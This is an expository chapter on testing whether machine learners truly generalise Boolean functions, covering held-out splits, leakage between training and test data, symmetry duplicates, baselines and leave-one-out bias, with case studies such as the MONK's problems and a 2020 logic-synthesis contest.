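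The experimenter can test all 128 rows of a table this small, so there is seldom a reason to stop at 30. A full test gives the exact number of rows this trained system gets wrong, so no confidence limit is needed. It does not show whether the learner would do as well with other training rows, other random starting parameters or another target function.

Knowing the error exactly does not rule out luck. In the parity example, the experimenter tested all four withheld rows. A learner that answered them by flipping coins could get all four right. Its whole table would then be correct, so the claim about the map would be true, but the claim about the learner would still be false, because another set of flips would probably get at least one row wrong.

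### Using more splits and more seeds

When rows are scarce, the cheapest remedy is to repeat the experiment with different rows withheld. There are 1,820 ways to withhold four rows from sixteen, and each row is among the withheld ones in 455 of them. A small network trains quickly enough for an experimenter to try them all, starting afresh each time. (Withholding one row at a time gives only sixteen splits and can mislead, because removing a row tips the balance of answers among the rest.)

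The two learners from the parity example score very differently across the 1,820 splits. The lookup table's 7,280 predictions are random guesses, so its average accuracy will almost certainly be within two percentage points of 50%. The rule-finding learner scores 100% on every split. It needs at least one pair of neighbouring training rows for each input, and the full table has eight such pairs per input. Withholding four rows can break at most four of them, so at least four always remain.

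However, the 1,820 splits all reuse the same sixteen rows, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A program that answered withheld rows from a fixed list of sixteen guesses, written without any knowledge of the target, would score 100% on every split if the list happened to match parity. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536, and extra splits cannot reduce it, because the list has only sixteen guesses to get right. A perfect score is still strong evidence against luck, but the size of the table limits how strong that evidence can be. Retraining with every answer reversed would expose this program too.

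Neural networks add another source of variation, because their training starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed, and two seeds can lead to different functions from the same training rows. An experimenter has to run several seeds on each split to tell whether a bad score came from the rows or from the starting parameters. The report should then give the spread of scores, or at least the worst one, along with the average. A network that scores 100% from half its seeds and 50% from the others has the same average as one that always scores 75%, but only the first ever finds the function.

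### Choosing the target functions in advance

Repeated splits show how a learner handles one function. To draw conclusions about a class of functions, an experimenter has to test several, which creates a new opportunity to select favourable results. A learner that guesses by coin flip on ten functions, with four withheld rows each, has a 48% chance of a perfect score on at least one.

The problem is worse if the experimenter can choose the function after seeing the outputs. Sixteen functions fit the training rows, and one of them matches whatever the learner answers on the four withheld rows. Any learner, even one that always answers 0, can therefore look perfect on some target. Experimenters can prevent this by writing down the targets, or a rule for drawing them at random, before training and reporting the result for every target. The targets have to be specified because every learner's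 average accuracy on the withheld rows is 50% over all functions.

Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) give an example of such a report in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*. They trained neural networks on sets of Boolean formulas, many of them encoding questions such as whether three colours are enough to colour a graph so that no two linked points match. For each formula, they divided a sample of input patterns into five parts and trained five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. They reported the average accuracy over the formulas in a set, the lowest accuracy, and the share of formulas on which the network made no test errors.

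The last measure, the share of formulas learned without a test error, was the most revealing. It was around 65% for the smallest and largest three-colour problems and close to 90% for most sizes in between. In one family of five-colour problems it ranged from 100% down to 26%. Reporting only one favourable formula from that family would have hidden most of this variation. Average and minimum accuracy were generally close to 100%, so on their own they could suggest that all the sets were about equally easy.

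In that study, "perfectly learned" means no errors on the sample. For each formula, Tavares and colleagues aimed for a sample of 500 patterns that make it true, from a table far too large to test in full. By the rule of three, 500 correct answers out of 500 are consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6% on such patterns, averaged over the five trained networks.

### Adding inputs

A larger table gives stronger evidence from a single run. Withholding half the rows of a seven-input table leaves 64 rows for the test, compared with eight for a four-input table. Random guessing gets all eight rows right one time in 256, but has practically no chance of getting all 64 right.

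Larger tables take more training. In Tesauro and Janssens's study, parity took about 1,200 presentations with four inputs and roughly 100,000 with seven, although those networks were trained on every row. Seven-input parity is also a different function from four-input parity. Success on it is good evidence that the learner can find parity from incomplete data, but it doesn't show that twelve rows would be enough to find the four-input version.

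### Evidence from fit and simplicity

An experimenter can sometimes do without held-out rows, because a simple rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit it by chance. The learning-theory bound introduced earlier makes this precise.

Suppose we fix a set of H candidate functions before seeing any data, and call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of the table's rows. A bad candidate fits one randomly drawn row with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent draws with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the draws is at most H × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the earlier formula, ε = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m. The guarantee covers every candidate that fits all the draws, so the learner can choose any of them.

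Conjunctions are a convenient example. A conjunction is an AND of some of the inputs, possibly with some reversed, such as "the first input is 1 and the third is 0". Each input must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, which makes 3^n conjunctions of n inputs. With δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Inputs | Random rows drawn | ln H | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 21.97 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.39 | 46% |

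In the 20-input case, the 1,000 draws cover less than 0.1% of a table with about a million rows, yet a conjunction that fits them all is probably right on at least 97.5% of the table. In the four-input case, the bound is nearly useless even with sixteen draws from a sixteen-row table, because it applies to random draws, which can repeat. Sixteen such draws include only about ten different rows on average. If the experimenter instead supplied each row once, a conjunction that fit them all would have no errors.

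The same formula applies to a held-out test, which checks one function fixed before the test rows were drawn. H is then 1, ln H is 0, and the bound becomes ln 20 / m, the rule of three again. A training row gives weaker evidence because the learner picked its function to fit that row. For conjunctions of 20 inputs, fitting 1,000 training rows gives the same guarantee as getting 120 held-out rows right. For conjunctions of four inputs, sixteen training draws give the same guarantee as between six and seven held-out ones.

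All this depends on choosing the candidates in advance. An experimenter who trains a network capable of computing any function, and afterwards notices that its outputs match a conjunction, cannot use 3^n for H, because the network could have learned a function that isn't a conjunction. With all 65,536 functions of four inputs as candidates, the bound for sixteen draws is 88%. If the learner favours some functions over others instead of choosing from a fixed list, another version of the bound replaces ln H with ln(1/P(f)), where P(f) is a weight given to function f before seeing the data and the weights add up to at most 1. Simple functions get a tighter guarantee only if the experimenter gave them larger weights beforehand.

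Even an error below 2.5% is easy to achieve when the target function has the same output on nearly every row. A conjunction of six inputs is 1 on one row in 64, so always answering 0 is wrong on only 1.6% of the table.

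## Making sure the test inputs are new

A test row is evidence of learning only if the learner never received its answer. An experimenter who draws test rows at random from the whole table breaks this condition, because some of them will be training rows. If the learner has seen a share p of the table, a lookup table with coin-flip guesses answers that share of the test from storage and gets half of the rest right by luck. Its expected score is

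p + (1 − p)/2.

For twelve training rows out of sixteen this comes to 87.5%, the same figure as the lookup table's whole-table accuracy in the parity example.

### Fresh examples that are mostly old

Experimenters rarely put training rows into a test on purpose. It tends to happen when a program makes up examples as it goes. Suppose the program draws 1,000 random eight-bit patterns for training and then another 1,000 for testing. Nothing in the code copies a row from one set to the other, but only 256 patterns exist. On average, m random draws from a table of 2^n rows cover a share

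1 − (1 − 1/2^n)^m

of it, which is 98% here. Only about 20 of the 1,000 test examples are new, and they are repeats of about five patterns. A lookup table would score 99%.

| Inputs | Rows | Share covered by 1,000 draws | Expected score of a lookup table with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 61% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 50% |

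Many experimenters draw new examples at every training step, so training and test inputs can overlap heavily even for a twelve-input function. A hundred steps of 100 examples each make 10,000 draws, which cover 91% of the table's 4,096 rows.

If the table is small, the program can list every row once, shuffle the list and split it into a training set and a test set. If the table is too large to list, the program can record the training patterns and reject any test pattern that matches one of them.

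### The MONK's problems

In 1991, participants at a summer school in Belgium tried nineteen learning methods on the same three tasks. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) published the results in *The MONK's Problems*. Advocates of each method, often its inventors, ran it themselves, so no method did worse because a rival used it badly.

Each input is a robot described by six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether it smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. These attributes have 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, so there are 432 possible robots. The arithmetic for Boolean functions still applies even though some attributes have more than two values, because the answer is yes or no and the table is small enough to list.

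In problem 2, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value (round head, round body, smiling, holding a sword, red jacket, wearing a tie). The programs trained on 169 randomly chosen robots and were tested on all 432, including those 169. *MONK's Problems* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1992) nevertheless describes the table as "partitioned into a train and test set", which would normally mean that the two sets share no rows.

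The 432 robots include 142 members, 64 of which are among the 169 training robots. A lookup table that outputs "no" for any robot it has not stored correctly classifies all 169 training robots and the 185 non-members among the other 263. That is 354 out of 432, or 81.9%. Of the 24 scores for problem 2 that Thrun (1991) listed in *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, 17 are lower. They include 67.9% for ID3, which builds a decision tree that tests one attribute at a time, and 69.0% for CN2, which builds a list of if-then rules.

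We can recover the held-out accuracy from a whole-table score if we assume that the program got all its training rows right. With a reported accuracy of a, it is

(432 × a − 169) / 263.

| Learner | Accuracy on all 432 rows | Held-out accuracy, if all training rows are right |
|---|---|---|
| ID3, plain version | 66.7% | 45% |
| ID3 | 67.9% | 47% |
| CN2 | 69.0% | 49% |
| Lookup table with coin | 69.6% | 50% |
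| Assistant Professional (decision tree) | 81.25% | 69% |
| Lookup table answering "no" | 81.9% | 70% |
| AQ17-HCI (rules with constructed attributes) | 93.1% | 89% |
| Backpropagation | 100% | 100% |

The assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because problem 2 has no wrong answers in its training data and an unpruned tree can keep splitting until it fits every row. The plain version of ID3 grew a tree with 95 leaves for 169 training rows, fewer than two rows per leaf. Assistant Professional's tree was reportedly unpruned too. The assumption is less safe for CN2, which was designed to tolerate noisy data. Each training row that a program missed means it got one more held-out row right. But ID3's held-out score would still be below that of the lookup table that answers "no" unless ID3 had missed at least 61 of its 169 training rows.

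Scores below 50% on the held-out rows are plausible because problem 2 resembles parity, as Thrun and colleagues point out, and a program that expects similar inputs to have the same answer tends to get parity wrong. The overlap between training and test rows doesn't affect the perfect scores, because a program that is right on all 432 rows is also right on the 263 new ones.

Anyone repeating this calculation should check the class counts first. In the second chapter of the report, Bala and eight co-authors call the robots outside the class "positive" and the members "negative", the reverse of the first chapter. They give the counts for the full table as 190 and 142, which add up to 332 instead of 432, so the 190 must be 290. Counting the robots with exactly two first values gives 142, which confirms that the members are the smaller class. A reader who took "positive" to mean membership would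 credit the lookup table with 247 correct answers, or 57%, and conclude that ID3 had beaten it.

The overlap became worse when the data moved online. On OpenML, a site for sharing datasets and results, Thrun's *monks-problems-2* (2014) joins the training and test files into one table of 601 rows so that users can divide the data in other ways. Each of the 169 training robots now appears twice. The class counts of 395 and 206 confirm the correction above, since 290 + 105 = 395 and 142 + 64 = 206. The site also offers the original split, but its task list for *monks-problems-2* records more than 391,000 runs with tenfold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the rows as the test set once. If the division is random, about half the rows in each test set have an exact copy in the training data. Under this procedure, a lookup table that answers "no" to anything new would score about 85% on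 the merged table, compared with 67% on a table that lists each robot once.

### Off-training-set error and error over all inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a test should leave out the training rows. Wolpert measures off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs outside the training data, and regards it as the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most of learning theory instead measures error over all inputs, so a test input may repeat a training input. When every row is equally likely to be tested, Wolpert's measure is one minus held-out accuracy, and the usual measure is one minus whole-table accuracy.

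Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected to Wolpert's use of OTS error in a no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem's test set changes with the training set, because it always excludes the inputs the learner trained on. Baxter compared this to an adversary who looks at the training data before choosing the test.

If we fix the test distribution in advance and require that it never overlap with any training set, it must give zero probability to every input that could appear in training. Baxter compares this to training a network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces, where nobody would expect good results. In practice, engineers try to draw training and test data from the same distribution, so Baxter concludes that the theorem has little relevance to machine learning.

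Baxter is right that the test in the theorem depends on the training set, but letting the two overlap does not help a learner infer anything. Suppose a learner fits its training rows, which make up a share s of the truth table. Averaged over all Boolean functions, its error over all inputs is (1 − s)/2. A lookup table that flips a coin for unseen rows has the same error. The improvement over an error of one half comes entirely from rows that were in the training set.

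Baxter also argues that the theorem's negative conclusion does not carry over to very large input spaces, because test inputs can still repeat training inputs there, even if they almost never do. The theorem's condition does fail in that case, but the average error hardly changes. With 1,000 different training rows from a 20-input table, it is 49.95% instead of 50%.

Off-training-set error is less disputed for a single experiment, because Baxter accepts it as a reasonable candidate when there is just one training set. The two measures are almost equal when the training rows are a tiny part of the table. They differ more when the training rows are a large part of it, or when some inputs are much more common than others. In the second case, a few stored answers may cover most of what a user asks.

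Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that if the labels are partly random, a learner still has something to estimate on inputs it has already seen. Training rows can then be useful in a test, as in Problem 3 of the MONK's problems. Six of its 122 training robots had wrong labels, and the test was again all 432 robots, this time with the right labels. Five programs scored 100%, so they must have classified all six mislabelled robots correctly, whereas a lookup table would have repeated the wrong labels.

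To estimate how often a system will be right in use, where it will meet both old and new inputs, an experimenter should measure error over that whole mixture. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of whether the system has learned the function or only memorised its training examples.

### New rows with old content

Removing exact copies of training rows does not always make the test inputs new, because two rows can be different strings but differ only in ways that never affect the function's output.

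Suppose the target is the parity of three of the 40 inputs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible strings, so with 1,000 random training strings and 1,000 random test strings, the chance that any test string also appears in the training data is about one in a million. But the three relevant inputs have only eight patterns, and each appears about 125 times in the training data. A learner that has found those three inputs can store eight answers and score 100% on the test. It could do the same if the target were any of the other 255 functions of those inputs.

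Finding the right inputs is still an achievement, because there are 9,880 ways to choose three inputs from 40. If the learner picks a wrong set, training rows that agree on all three chosen inputs will have different answers, so no table of eight answers can fit them. There are 9,880 × 256, or about 2.5 million, ways to choose three inputs and fill in a table for them. The learning-theory bound implies that a learner that fits 1,000 random rows with one of these has, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 1.8% on further random rows. The bound does not assume parity, so a perfect score is evidence that the learner inferred answers it was not given, but not that it uses a parity rule. To test for a parity rule, an experimenter would have to withhold from training every row with a particular pattern of the relevant inputs.

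The same thing happens in small tables. If only three of seven inputs matter and the experimenter trains on a random half of the 128 rows, the chance that at least one of the eight combinations of values for those three inputs is missing from the training rows is less than 1 in 20,000.

In Problem 1 of the MONK's problems, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, so only three of the six attributes matter. These three have 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations of values, each shared by twelve robots. The training set has 124 robots, and a random set of that size misses fewer than one of the 36 combinations on average. Nearly every held-out robot therefore matches some training robot on all three attributes.

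In problem 2, the label depends only on which of the six attributes have their first value, so the 432 robots reduce to 64 yes/no patterns. With 169 random training robots, on average only about 25 of the 263 held-out robots have a pattern absent from the training set. A learner might therefore get a perfect held-out score mostly by noticing that only first values matter, with little need to learn the rule "exactly two".

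We know what rule one of the programs, AQ17-DCI, learned because Thrun and colleagues print it. AQ17-DCI constructs new attributes from the old ones, and it built one that counts how many attributes have their first value. The rule puts a robot in the class when this count equals 2. This kind of count was on its default list of attributes to try, so the program's bias suited the problem unusually well.

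### Mirrored pairs and other symmetries

Symmetry produces hidden duplicates even when the function depends on every input variable. Addition gives the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), so a learner that has stored the result for one pair and ignores order can answer the other without adding.

The truth table for whether two four-bit numbers add up to 16 or more has 256 rows. The two numbers are equal in 16 rows, and the other 240 rows form 120 pairs that differ only in the order of the numbers, so both rows in a pair have the same output. The experimenter trains on a random half of the rows. If a lookup table doesn't contain a held-out row, it can check for the row with the numbers swapped, and guess at random only if that is missing too. It finds the swapped row for about 47% of the held-out rows and guesses half of the rest correctly, so its expected held-out accuracy is about 74%.

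The effect is larger when there are many possible answers, as in the addition modulo 113 that Liu and Lu used. After training on a random half of the table, the same trick gives a held-out accuracy of about 50%, while random guessing gives less than 1%. A reader who compared the accuracy only with random guessing might think the system had half learned to add.

The experimenter can fix this by treating each mirrored pair as one item and putting both rows on the same side of the split. The four-bit example then has 120 pairs and 16 single rows, which makes 136 items to divide. If the experiment is already over, the experimenter can instead score the held-out rows whose swapped row was in the training set separately from the other held-out rows. A learner that only swaps will get nearly all of the first group right and do no better than chance on the second.

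Parity and majority have a much larger symmetry because their answer depends only on the number of ones, so rearranging a pattern never changes the answer. In the parity example, the withheld rows 0010, 0101, 1011 and 1100 contain one, two, three and two ones, and the twelve training rows include other patterns with each of these counts. A learner that counts the ones and stores one answer for each count gets all four right without learning that the answers alternate as the count increases.

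Seven-input parity has 128 rows but only eight possible counts of ones. A learner that memorises the output for each count, after training on a random half of the rows, makes on average fewer than one error on the 64 held-out rows. It is likely to get only 0000000 and 1111111 wrong, because each is the only row with its number of ones.

Whether this is a flaw in the test depends on the claim. The learner has worked out answers it did not receive, and its map may be entirely correct. If it discovered from the training rows that order doesn't matter, it has learned something true about the function. If its designer built that in, for example by sorting the inputs first, the rearranged rows reach the learner as exact copies of training rows, and the experimenter should count them as such. In both cases, the score does not show that the learner could predict the answer for a new number of ones.

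### When each example is a whole function

So far, each example has been one row of one truth table. Some systems learn from many functions at once, and a new row may not be the right kind of new input for testing them.

d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023), in *Boolformer*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to read a truth table and write a formula for it using AND, OR and NOT. Each training example is a randomly generated function, with its table as the input and its formula as the target. In the first version of the task the system receives the complete table, for functions of up to ten inputs. No rows remain to withhold, and a correct formula only reproduces answers that the system can already read off the table. The thing it has to infer is the formula, so the experimenter has to test it on functions that were not in the training data.

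The researchers asked how often a test function might have appeared in training. There are 65,536 functions of four inputs, fewer than the number of training examples, so the system could have seen them all. There are about 4.3 billion functions of five inputs, far more than it could have seen. However, the generator favours functions with simple formulas, so repeats are more likely than if it produced every function equally often.

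d'Ascoli and colleagues sampled up to 100 different functions for each number of inputs and counted how often each one's exact truth table appeared among 300,000 training examples. The average count fell roughly exponentially as the number of inputs grew and reached zero at seven. They concluded that memorisation could not explain good results on functions of seven or more inputs.

The check is sensible but weaker at seven inputs than at ten. The training settings imply at least 66 million examples in a full run, more than 200 times as many as the check covered. By the rule of three, finding no match in 30 million comparisons (100 functions against 300,000 examples) is compatible with a match rate of about one in 10 million. At that rate, each function would still appear six or seven times in the full run. The exponential decline makes repeats much less likely for larger functions. Recording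 the truth table of every training function and excluding those functions from the test would be stricter.

Checking for exact matches also misses functions that differ only in the names of their inputs. "The first input and the second" and "the third input and the fifth" have different truth tables but nearly the same formula. With seven inputs, renaming the inputs, negating any of them and negating the output can turn one function into as many as 1,290,240 different tables. A system that recognises a function from training after such changes has done more than look it up, but less than work out a formula from scratch.

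Because of these limits, some of the system's successes are better evidence than others that it can derive a formula. It found an exact formula for a comparator, which computes whether one five-bit number is larger than another. That function has ten inputs, so the system is very unlikely to have reproduced a stored copy. For parity it succeeded only up to four inputs, exactly the range in which it could have seen every function, so this success is poor evidence that it can derive a parity formula. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the failure on larger parities to the length of the formulas, which may well be right, since without an XOR gate even four-input parity took 35 two-input gates.

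In a second version of the task, the system receives only some of the rows, so the researchers could test it on new functions and new rows together. The functions had up to 120 inputs, of which at most six affected the answer, and the system received between 30 and 300 rows with some bits flipped at random. A new row could still match one of those rows on every relevant input. Six relevant inputs have 64 possible patterns. If rows were drawn uniformly at random, 300 would cover about 99% of the patterns and 30 would cover about 38%. The actual coverage was probably lower, because the researchers made each row by changing a few bits of the previous one. With 300 rows, a correct answer on a new row may require little more than finding the relevant inputs and handling the noise. With 30, the system more often has to answer for a pattern it has not seen.

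## Simple rules that the score must beat

A held-out score above 50% on a yes/no test is weak evidence that a learner has found the function. Flipping a coin gets 50% on average, and for many functions a very simple rule does much better. In problem 2 of the MONK's problems, a lookup table that output "no" for every new robot beat most of the competing programs.

Five simple rules take little enough computation to run alongside any experiment. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the rules are to give the same answer every time, copy the answer of the nearest training row, copy a single input, take a weighted vote of the inputs, and check a short series of conditions on the inputs.

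### Always giving the same answer

The AND of eight inputs is 1 on one row of 256, so a rule that always answers 0 gets 99.6% of the table right. Withholding a random half of the rows doesn't make AND a useful test. If the row with answer 1 is in the training half, every held-out answer is 0 and the constant rule scores 100%. If that row is in the held-out half, the training data contain only 0s and give no evidence that the function is ever 1.

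Milder imbalance matters too. The AND of three of the eight inputs is 1 on 32 rows, so always answering 0 scores 87.5%. A common remedy is balanced accuracy, which weights the two answers equally:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on rows whose answer is 1 + accuracy on rows whose answer is 0) / 2.

A constant rule gets 100% on one kind of row and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%. Suppose the held-out half contains 16 ones and 112 zeros, and a network gets 4 of the ones and 110 of the zeros right. Its ordinary accuracy is 89.1%, slightly better than the 87.5% from always answering zero, but its balanced accuracy is 61.6%.

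The experimenter should also report accuracy on the zeros and on the ones separately. This network almost always answers 0, yet it has the same balanced accuracy as a network that gets about 62% of each right. The test has only 16 ones, so changing the answer on one of them moves the balanced accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

Another remedy is to change which inputs appear. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, noticed that a rule that always gives the same answer would score close to 100% on conjunctions if they drew the inputs uniformly at random, so they drew the inputs differently to even out the answers. That rule still scored 69.9%, so a model had to beat that score instead of 50%.

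A constant answer can beat guessing on multiple-choice tests too. *Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark of logical questions about pictures, includes questions on which uniform guessing would score 16.9% and always answering "B" would score 19.2%, because B is the most frequent correct answer. With extended reasoning off or at a minimum, the models scored between 16.5% and 43.0%, so the lowest score was below that of always answering "B". On the yes/no questions they scored between 48.5% and 50.6%, about the same as a constant answer.

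### Rules that look at the inputs

Copying the nearest training row works when similar patterns have similar answers. Take seven-input majority, with a random half of the 128 rows for training. More than 99% of held-out rows have at least one training row at distance 1, and if there are several, the rule picks one at random. A pattern with at most two ones or at least five has the same answer as all seven of its neighbours, so the rule gets it right. There are 58 such patterns. The other 70 have three or four ones and share their answer with only three of their seven neighbours. The expected accuracy is

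(58 + 70 × 3/7) / 128,

or about 69%. On seven-input parity, every neighbour has the opposite answer. The rule succeeds only on the 0.6% of held-out rows that have no training row at distance 1, where it copies from a row at distance 2.

A linear rule outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and a decision tree tests one input at a time. The table compares all five rules on three functions of seven inputs. For the nearest-row rule, it shows the average held-out accuracy after training on a random half of the truth table's rows. For the others, it shows the highest accuracy that any rule of that kind reaches on the full truth table.

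| Rule | Majority | Parity | AND of three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Nearest training row | 69% | 0.6% | 89% |
| One input, copied or reversed | 66% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Linear rule | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Decision tree with at most three questions | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Which simple rule is strongest depends on the function. On majority, a network that scores 65% on held-out rows does worse than copying the answer of the nearest training row, and a weighted vote is enough for a perfect score. On parity, the best linear rules include majority with its answers reversed, which is right on 84 of the 128 rows.

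A rule fitted to half the rows usually scores lower on the other half than these figures suggest, because the number of rows it gets right over the whole table is fixed. Each input matches majority on exactly 84 rows, so if the best input on the training rows matches 46 of those 64, it matches 38 of the held-out rows, or 59%. The drop can be larger for parity, where any decision tree that checks at most six inputs per row gets exactly 64 of the 128 rows right. If such a tree fits 48 training rows, it gets 16 of the 64 held-out rows right. Experimenters should therefore fit each baseline to the network's training rows and score it on the same held-out rows.

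### Answering the opposite of a neighbour

On parity, the nearest-row rule is wrong so often that a learner can score well by reversing it. If the learner stores its 64 training rows, finds one that differs from the new pattern in a single place, and gives the opposite answer, it gets more than 99% of held-out rows right without counting ones.

Whether this counts as learning the function depends on where the reversal came from. If a designer built it in, the designer supplied the most important fact about parity, and the training rows provide only starting points. Retraining with every answer reversed would detect a hard-wired parity program but not this one, because its answers come from stored rows and would be reversed too. Retraining on a different function does detect it, since the built-in reversal scores about 31% on majority.

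A learner could also discover the reversal from its training rows. A random half of the seven-input table contains about 111 pairs of training rows at distance 1. The two answers differ in every pair for parity, but in only about 31% of pairs for majority. A learner that checks these pairs before deciding whether to copy or reverse would score about 99% on parity and 69% on majority. That counts as functional learning, although the learner has inferred only one yes/no fact about neighbouring patterns.

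The rule-finding learner in the four-input example applied the same fact repeatedly, so it could reach any pattern from 0000. The stored table applies it only once, so it can answer only patterns next to a training row. A random half split hardly distinguishes the two, because on average fewer than one of the 64 held-out rows has no training neighbour. With only 16 training rows, the stored table's accuracy would drop to about 81%, because it would have to guess on rows without a training neighbour, while a learner that considers only parities would still nearly always identify the function.

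### How leaving out one row reverses the score

Withholding one row at a time keeps all the other rows for training, which is attractive for a small table, but on a balanced function it gives the simplest baseline a score of 0%. Seven-input parity, for example, has 64 ones and 64 zeros. If the withheld answer is 1, the training rows contain 63 ones and 64 zeros, so a rule that predicts the more common training answer predicts 0. If the withheld answer is 0, the rule predicts 1, so it is wrong in all 128 runs. A rule that predicts the less common training answer scores 100%, although neither rule uses the inputs.

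Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the same thing happens with ordinary data and learners. They measured how often a model ranks a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 means no skill and 1 is perfect. A dummy model that outputs the negative of the average training answer scored 1 on random data. Logistic regression, a linear method that outputs a probability, averaged 0.23 on random data instead of the 0.5 a fair test would give. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a rule using the five nearest examples both averaged 0.48. The bias is largest for learners that depend most on the average training answer.

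Withholding more rows weakens the effect but does not remove it. When Austin and colleagues withheld 100 examples at a time from sets of 250 to 300, the dummy model still averaged 0.55. For a balanced seven-input function with a random half of the rows withheld, always giving the more common training answer is correct on about 46% of the withheld rows on average, because the answer that is more common in the training half is less common in the withheld half.

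Austin and colleagues correct for this by also removing a random training example with the opposite answer to the withheld one. In the parity example, this always leaves 63 ones and 63 zeros. On 49 public datasets, the correction raised the median score of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The correction also helps explain a leave-one-out score near zero on parity. If the uneven number of ones and zeros caused the failure, rebalancing should move the score towards 50%, but a learner that copies the answers of neighbouring examples will still get almost everything wrong.

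### The 2020 logic-synthesis contest

Logic synthesis is the automatic design of circuits for Boolean functions. The usual aim is a small circuit that is correct on every row the designer specifies. In 2020 the organisers of a contest at a logic-synthesis workshop asked instead for small circuits that were correct on unseen rows. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Neto and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The 100 functions included outputs of adders and multipliers, pieces of logic from existing circuit designs, and image-classification tasks. For each function, the ten teams received 6,400 rows for training and 6,400 for validation. The organisers kept another 6,400 for the test and limited each circuit to 5,000 AND gates.

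A circuit that fits the training rows exactly is easy to build but enormous. In *OPTDTALS*, Hu and Cai (2024) used a standard synthesis program to make such circuits, which averaged about 128,600 gates. They observed that the circuits overfitted, meaning that the fit did not carry over to new rows. One contest team measured the gap between training and new rows for a similar method, a network of randomly connected lookup tables, which reproduced 98.37% of the training answers.

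| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of lookup tables | 98.37% | 72.68% | 64,004 |
| Plain decision trees | 90.41% | 80.15% | 304 |
| Depth-limited trees (Hu and Cai) | 86.46% | 83.25% | 128 |
| Trees that can test combinations of inputs | 92.47% | 85.23% | 241 |
| Contest winner | not given | 88.69% | 2,518 |

Memorising nearly all the training rows gave the lowest test accuracy in the table. Decision trees fitted fewer training rows and did better on new ones, which is why Rai and colleagues describe trees and forests as a strong baseline. The accuracy of trees also varied greatly between functions. Hu and Cai's trees averaged 97.8% on one group of existing circuit outputs but 62.2% on square-root circuits.

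The contest results cast doubt on their claim to beat an earlier tree method. They list one team's trees at 81.94% on the test rows, below their own 83.25%, but the contest results give that team 85.95%. Their own trees are much smaller by either set of figures.

Even the 72.68% score may be partly due to imbalance between 0s and 1s in the functions' outputs. Five of the contest functions depend only on how many of their 16 inputs are ones. One of these outputs 1 when the count is from six to ten, which covers about 79% of all input patterns, so always answering 1 would achieve that score. For the other four, the best constant answer gets between 55% and 79% of the truth table right.

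The winning team said its most important method was matching the data to standard functions. Its members sorted the training patterns and recognised adders, multipliers and square-root circuits, although the organisers had tried to discourage this. Another team used a similar method to identify 25 of the 40 arithmetic functions it considered, with close to 100% accuracy. Since the test rows were hidden, these scores are good evidence that the circuits computed the right functions. They are weaker evidence of what a general learning program could infer, because the engineers supplied the candidate functions and used the training rows only to choose among them.

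One team's modified decision tree scored more than 90% on an adder output where other methods failed, but the score depended on the order of the inputs. The winning team found that when no input looked better than the others, the program chose the last one, which happened to be the most informative. After they shuffled the inputs, accuracy fell to an average of 59% over ten tries. The hidden test could not have revealed this, because its rows used the same input order as the training rows. Shuffling the input order in both sets and retraining is an easy check.

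The team that built the modified tree reported that neither decision trees nor Espresso, a standard program for simplifying circuits, could learn a parity function from 90% of its truth table. A decision tree normally splits first on the input that best separates outputs of one from outputs of zero, but for parity no single input separates them at all. The same team did well on parity with a neural network whose units apply a sine function, which suits parity because the output alternates as the number of ones in the input rises.

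### Functions inferred from a prompt

A language model can receive its training rows and a test row in the same prompt. The prompt lists patterns with their answers and ends with a new pattern, which the model has to answer without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers from scratch for this task on many prompts, each describing a randomly chosen function. They then compared the transformers' accuracy on the last pattern of a prompt with that of several simple rules.

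| Function | Inputs | Patterns in prompt | Constant answer | Nearest row | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 28 | 70 | 69.9% | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 55.5% | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Parity of two inputs | 10 | 140 | 50.6% | 81.7% | 53.7% |
| Parity of an unknown subset | 20 | 140 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 50.6% |

On majority, a crude linear rule scored 80.9%, so the transformer beat the best simple rule by about 11 percentage points. Comparing it only with the constant answer would suggest a lead of 36 points. On the parity of two inputs, the transformer scored far below the nearest-row rule, which does well because eight of the ten possible one-bit changes don't affect the answer. In a parity of all ten inputs, every one-bit change flips the answer.

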